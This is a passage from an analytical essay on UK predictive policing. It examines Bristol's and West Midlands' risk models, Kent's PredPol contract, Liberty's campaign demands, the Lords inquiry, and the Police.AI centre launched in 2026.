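The force's exclusion of sensitive data is least convincing in its work with Bristol City Council. In 2016 they launched the Think Family Database, which holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents. It combined police intelligence with information on schooling, housing and mental health. Staff used it to build a model to predict which children were at risk of sexual exploitation and, in 2019, another for criminal exploitation.

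The models did not use gender or ethnicity, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). They did use rent arrears, housing support and free school meals, which are fairly direct signs of poverty. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned about such proxies in 2018. Poverty can be relevant to a child's need for help, so these data may have had a legitimate use, but the results went to the police as well as to social workers. IICSA's *Predictive analytics*, part of a national inquiry into child sexual abuse, describes a weekly list of children at heightened risk sent to a police operation called Topaz.

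The models got worse without the council's data. The police wanted to score children across all five council areas in the region with the same method, but could not agree data-sharing deals with the other councils, so they used only police records. This removed the data that critics considered most intrusive, but the model now mostly reflected contact with the police. Bristol staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and one wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries.

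Social Finance, a non-profit organisation that reviewed the database in 2023, called the risk scores its "weakest element" but found that the database itself could help staff respond sooner. The Bristol Cable (2026) reports that the council and police shut down both exploitation models that May.

Bristol staff did not defer to the program in the way Liberty describes. One spent a lot of time checking the 30 names on a list, then "kind of stopped doing that". Another would not mention a score in a meeting in case it was wrong. Gary Davies, the former police officer who led the project, said staff were not really using the scores because they neither understood nor valued them. The program's opacity seems to have led people to ignore it.

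This complicates the claim of automation bias but does not refute it. Most of the complaints came after the scores had become visibly bad, and staff are more likely to defer to plausible scores. Davies had an interest in playing down the models' influence, yet he too warned that staff might "see the computer say something" and stop using their own judgement. The reviewers also heard from council workers, who may behave differently from police officers looking for suspects.

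### West Midlands and the National Data Analytics Solution

NDAS aimed to give British forces a shared analytics service. It drew on police information about roughly five million people. Its violence model was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within 24 months, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The inputs excluded race and location but included past offences, the number of times a person had been a victim, mentions in intelligence reports and links to violent offenders.

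The police had commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, to review the plans. The BBC reported that the institute found them too vague about how the project would deal with the risks. NDAS later recognised one of these risks in terms close to Liberty's, warning in a briefing note that officers might rely too heavily on the output, which would unlawfully restrict their discretion.

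In November 2019 NDAS described the violence model as nearly ready for use. By spring 2020 its team had found coding errors that made the model unworkable (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2020). The team returned with a version that concentrated on the 100 people at highest risk. In July the ethics committee, chaired by Oswald, unanimously advised rejecting it because NDAS had not shown that the model improved on existing decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, or how it would protect young people from harmful interventions (*Ethics Committee* minutes, July 2020).

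NDAS paused the model and by late 2021 was proposing a separate violent crime tool with no predictive element, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021).

The committee also had trouble getting clear error rates. NDAS said that another model, for detecting modern slavery, had a recall of 60.6%, but put the "actual" figure for missed cases at 17.02%. A recall of 60.6% means the model misses 39.4% of the cases it should find, so the lower figure must be a share of a larger total. The committee asked NDAS to state instead how many people the model would flag, how many of those it would flag wrongly, and how many people it would miss.

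The project cost far less than the £48m the Guardian reported, a figure that may have a misplaced decimal point. The Home Office gave the project £4,465,000 for 2018/19, according to Big Brother Watch, which matches the BBC's £4.5m. The Independent reported that the government pledged another £5m in July 2019, bringing the total to about £9.5m.

### Kent's PredPol contract

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018 and did not mention bias in either of its two explanations. The Week's *Can you police by machine?* reports that Superintendent John Phillips said PredPol had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was "more challenging" to show that the force had reduced crime with the information. The force told the BBC that a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses had led it to look at alternatives.

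Phillips's distinction matters because an accurate map can still give officers little new information. This problem arose in the West Midlands in 2020, when the force's analysts presented a plan to forecast knife crime over four-week periods. The main hotspots were in and around city centres, where they had been for about 20 years. An analyst told the ethics committee that the real value would come from finding less obvious places, and that the team did not yet know whether the model could do this. Accuracy is also an unreliable test if patrols sent to the mapped areas add to the crime records, as in the feedback loops simulated for Oakland.

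### Missing records

Outsiders can trace the NDAS violence model from its launch to its rejection because the commissioner publishes the ethics committee's papers and minutes, as *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* notes. But when Social Finance wanted to test Bristol's models, it could not find the source code or the list of variables. Replies to FOI requests suggest that neither the council nor the police kept any record of why they stopped using the models. Davies may be right that the scores had little effect, but nobody can now check, and a child whom the models wrongly flagged or overlooked would probably never find out.

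Avon and Somerset says on its web page that a data science ethics group reviews each product. A spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues. Pegram asked the force in early 2024 how it was using his data. It did not confirm that he was on the Offender Management App until months later, after he had hired solicitors. It later said that he had no risk score because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years.

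Durham has been more open about HART's accuracy, but it has not released figures on how many people it charged or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment. Comparing those outcomes with each officer's own prediction and the suspect's ethnicity and postcode would test Liberty's claims about bias and deference far more directly than any accuracy rate.

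## Responses to the call for an end to predictive policing

Liberty's main demand, in a 2019 press release, was that UK police forces end their use of both predictive mapping and individual risk assessment programs, regardless of any further tests. "At the very least", Liberty said, forces should fully disclose how they use the programs. They should also explain clearly to the people affected and to the public when a program informs decisions. Liberty wanted investment in police technology to go to programs that actively reduce bias, and it wanted developers to assess the effects of new tools on human rights.

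The words "at the very least" make disclosure a minimum for forces that refuse to stop using predictive policing, so a force that published everything and carried on would still have rejected the main demand. According to the Law Gazette, Liberty wanted mapping to end because it relies on "problematic historical arrest data", and individual scoring to end because it encourages "discriminatory profiling". Disclosure would fix neither problem, though it would help people challenge the results.

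The recommendation on investment shows that Liberty did not oppose every police algorithm, but it thought education, housing, employment and social care were better ways to prevent crime.

### Police chiefs, the Guardian and Michael Cross

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers, replied that safeguards already existed. Its intelligence lead, Jon Drake, cited policing's ethical standards and "a significant amount of legislation", Silicon UK reported. He said forces always tried to balance safety with people's rights, including when they policed hotspots.

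General law can restrain police technology. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not met its duty to consider discrimination. The force could not fully assess the system because the manufacturer had kept details of it confidential, according to Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse* (2022). But the ruling came only after the force had used the cameras on the public. People can see a camera van but may never learn that a program has scored them, so Drake's argument is much stronger if forces also accept Liberty's demand for disclosure.

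Durham's chief constable, Michael Barton, defended the software more directly. He said he had a third less money than in 2010, and that his force was testing AI because it might avoid the "inherent biases" in custody sergeants' judgement. This is a reasonable point, since without a score a fallible person still makes the decision. Couchman answered that an algorithm only gives biased data a "neutral" appearance.

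HART was slightly more accurate than the officers, but an overall accuracy rate can't show whose mistakes were fairer. Barton's argument also conflicts with Durham's assurance that an experienced officer made every decision, because HART could do less about sergeants' biases the more freely they could overrule it.

Cross wrote that the Guardian endorsed Liberty's report when it was "barely off the press". He quoted its editorial as saying that machines can make human misjudgments "very much worse" and should "never be trusted with criminal justice". The editorial went further than Liberty, which wanted investment in programs that reduce bias. Its premise also doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a machine that can make a misjudgment worse might also correct one.

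Cross objected to the word "never" and wanted more trials. He doubted opponents' assumptions that algorithms must learn only from flawed police records and that officers will always defer to the algorithms. He argued that developers could draw on wider data and weight it. If evaluations found systematic bias, he suggested, the justice system could make rules about when officers should follow the machine. He compared this to motor insurance, where society has decided that insurers may not base individual premiums on sex, even though women are safer drivers on average.

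The evidence on wider data is mixed. Such data brought proxies into the models in Durham and Bristol, but Bristol's model got worse without it. Corrective rules, such as the one Ensign and colleagues tested in simulations, have better support.

Cross admitted that the insurance analogy was imperfect. A police force that drops race from its formula, as an insurer can drop a driver's sex, may still be using a proxy for race. His rules would also work only if someone found the bias first. Cross accepted this to some extent, since he agreed with Liberty that the methods must be transparent and noted that Durham had promised to publish its results in peer-reviewed journals. He rejected Liberty's call to end predictive policing, but his own proposal needs something close to its fallback demand for transparency.

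Others had already suggested controlled trials. In September 2018, a study by the University of Winchester and the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, called on the Home Office to set rules for how forces tested predictive tools.

### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

In September 2021 Liberty submitted its findings to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which was investigating new technology in the justice system. After a ten-month inquiry with 55 written contributions and 20 witness interviews, the committee published *Technology rules?* on 30 March 2022.

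The committee accepted the main argument about feedback loops. It wrote that predictive tools "entrench pre-existing patterns of discrimination", a phrase that also appears in Liberty's evidence. The shared wording doesn't prove that Liberty persuaded the committee, since other witnesses were also critical, including the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who said that police had adopted new technologies "just because we can".

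But the committee did not recommend an end to predictive policing. It proposed an independent national body, established by law, to set minimum scientific standards, certify each new technology and audit its use. The body could also impose temporary bans. A police force could therefore have kept a predictive program that met the body's standards.

The committee went further on disclosure than Liberty's fallback position. It wanted a "duty of candour" for the police and a mandatory register of algorithms, with possible penalties for bodies that refused to comply, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. It also wanted statutory ethics committees to examine whether each use was "legitimate, necessary and proportionate", which is close to the human rights assessment Liberty had recommended.

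The committee's findings weaken Drake's claim that existing safeguards were enough. It found no minimum scientific or ethical standard that an AI tool had to meet before the justice system could use it. Its chair, Baroness Hamwee, said members had identified more than 30 bodies with some role in oversight, and that this would make it almost impossible to hold anyone to account.

The government replied on 23 June 2022 in its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"*. It rejected most of the recommendations, as Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition* reports. The government was not convinced that a national body was needed, and argued that certification could be very expensive and create false confidence. It also argued that software which supports a decision is "very different from automated decision making", and pointed out that the public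 had come to accept fingerprinting and DNA analysis.

The distinction between supporting a decision and making one matters, but it depends on officers using their own judgement, which Liberty doubted they would do. Fingerprints and DNA are also a poor comparison for individual risk scores, because they help identify who committed a past crime, while a score concerns an offence the person may never commit.

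In a debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022), the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe said that transparency was "not optional", but he opposed mandatory rules on it because they could become a box-ticking exercise and restrict what the public learned. He also rejected a national statutory ethics committee, which he thought might override locally elected officials. Sharpe said that bans were for technologies with risks such as lethal force, and that the tools in the Lords report did not pose that level of risk.

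Ministers gave different answers about how people could challenge these tools. In January 2022 the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, told the committee that the courts should test new police technologies. Sharpe later said that court cases took a lot of resources and were best kept for exceptional circumstances. He directed people with concerns to the police inspectorate and the regulators for data protection, equality and police complaints. But people can't complain about a score they don't know about, and John Pegram needed solicitors to find out whether he was on Avon and Somerset Police's app.

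When a peer asked whether the technology worked, Sharpe said yes and gave examples of facial recognition, including about 100 identifications a month by South Wales Police. These examples are not evidence that crime prediction works.

### The police chiefs' covenant and Police.AI

On 28 September 2023 all members of the National Police Chiefs' Council endorsed a set of principles, Science & Technology in Policing's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*. The covenant requires police AI to be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, chief constables and police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding it, with support from ethics committees.

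This covers part of Liberty's demand for disclosure, but it leaves forces to judge themselves. In July 2026, Cardoso wrote that Liberty was "still waiting" for police chiefs to keep their promise. Cardoso is a campaigner, but Avon and Somerset's ethics group had never met, which is a good example of the problem.

The government then created a national body, but not the regulator the Lords had proposed. The Home Office announced this body, Police.AI, in January 2026 and launched it on 10 June. Liberty says it was created "at the start of 2026", which fits the announcement better than the launch.

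Sources differ on the budget of Police.AI, the national centre. Jacques (2026), in *New national AI centre 'will drive innovation' across forces*, described a £115m centre, and the minister Katz (2026) gave the same figure in a letter to another peer. At the launch, the government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026) put the centre's funding at £75m over three years, as part of £140m for police AI that also covers 40 more live facial recognition units. None of these sources explains the change. The £115m may have included other projects, since Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* described it more broadly as money to identify, test and scale new police AI. The £75m is the better figure for Police.AI because it is more recent and the government separated it from the wider programme.

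Police.AI comes closest to meeting Liberty's 2019 demand for disclosure. The government promised to have AI models independently tested for accuracy and bias, and to publish a registry of tools in use, with a first version by autumn 2026. The registry is to include details of testing, governance checks and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*. It would show which tools a force has, but not whether a tool had scored a particular person.

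The announcement of Police.AI's launch contained no plan to end predictive policing. Police.AI's priorities for its first year were digital evidence, AI-enabled crime such as deepfakes, and stolen goods. Its job is also to spread AI tools across forces and free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers, which could make it reluctant to conclude that a popular tool should be withdrawn.

Outside reviewers also cannot stop a force from using a tool. The College of Policing, which hosts Police.AI, issued its guidance *Governance* (2026) in the month of the launch. The guidance calls independent scrutiny "vital" but advisory. The chief constable still decides whether to deploy AI.

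### Liberty's demands in 2026

Liberty's current web page on predictive policing lists eight demands, which apply to all police AI. They differ from the recommendations in its 2019 press release.

| Subject | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive programs | End both types | Ban any AI system found to be unsafe or discriminatory |
| Assessment | Human rights impact assessment of new tools | Mandatory independent testing before use, then continuous monitoring |
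| Disclosure | Forces fully disclose their use of predictive programs | Police are fully transparent about their use of AI |
| People affected | Explain the use of a program to them | Tell them, with enough information to challenge the decision |
| Data | Not listed | Binding rules on what police can feed into AI |
| Responsibility | Not listed | A named person for each decision, trained officers and a traceable record |
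| Enforcement | Not listed | An independent regulator |
| Investment | Fund programs that reduce bias | Not listed |

The new list gives much more detail on safeguards but no longer includes a call for a general end to predictive policing. A program that passed the tests could stay in use. Liberty doesn't explain the change on the web page or in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, its petition with almost the same demands. The petition still calls predictive policing algorithms "discriminatory", so a strict enough test could end many of them. The outcome would depend largely on how the regulator defined discrimination, because a risk score generally can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

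Liberty is also inconsistent about who should enforce the rules. On the web page, it asks the government to turn Police.AI into an independent regulator, but in the petition it asks the government to "establish" one and does not mention Police.AI. A new body would avoid the conflict between promoting police AI and regulating it.

Other groups still want a general ban. Amnesty International UK's *Ban "Crime Predicting" Technology by Police* calls on governments across the UK to prohibit these systems and, in the meantime, to require transparency and give people ways to challenge decisions. Liberty's 2019 recommendations had a similar structure. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* asks supporters to press their councils for a ban, and in August 2026 the group promoted a coalition that wants an end to predictive policing and new legislation.

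Testing can't fully resolve these groups' disagreement with Liberty's current position. Amnesty objects that the programs threaten the presumption of innocence by targeting people before they have offended. That objection would apply even to an accurate and unbiased risk score. Liberty made a similar point to the Lords in 2021, calling such technologies "corrosive of the presumption of innocence".

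In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that forces should not have to wait for legislation whenever they wanted to use a new technology, because criminals follow no such rules. Cardoso agreed that a new law for each tool would be impractical, but argued that this was a reason to pass one overarching law and give a regulator the power to enforce it. The Lords had proposed a similar arrangement in 2022, with general principles in an act of Parliament and minimum standards in regulations. Such a law would largely meet Rowley's objection, since forces could adopt new tools under existing rules. Cardoso also wanted the government to fund a new tool only if the force could show that it was effective, safe and compatible with human rights.

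On 25 November 2026 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee announced another parliamentary inquiry, this one into technology in policing, with written evidence due by 3 February 2027. Its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026), does not name predictive policing. The committee asks how forces are adopting AI, what stops them from using it more effectively, and what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence.
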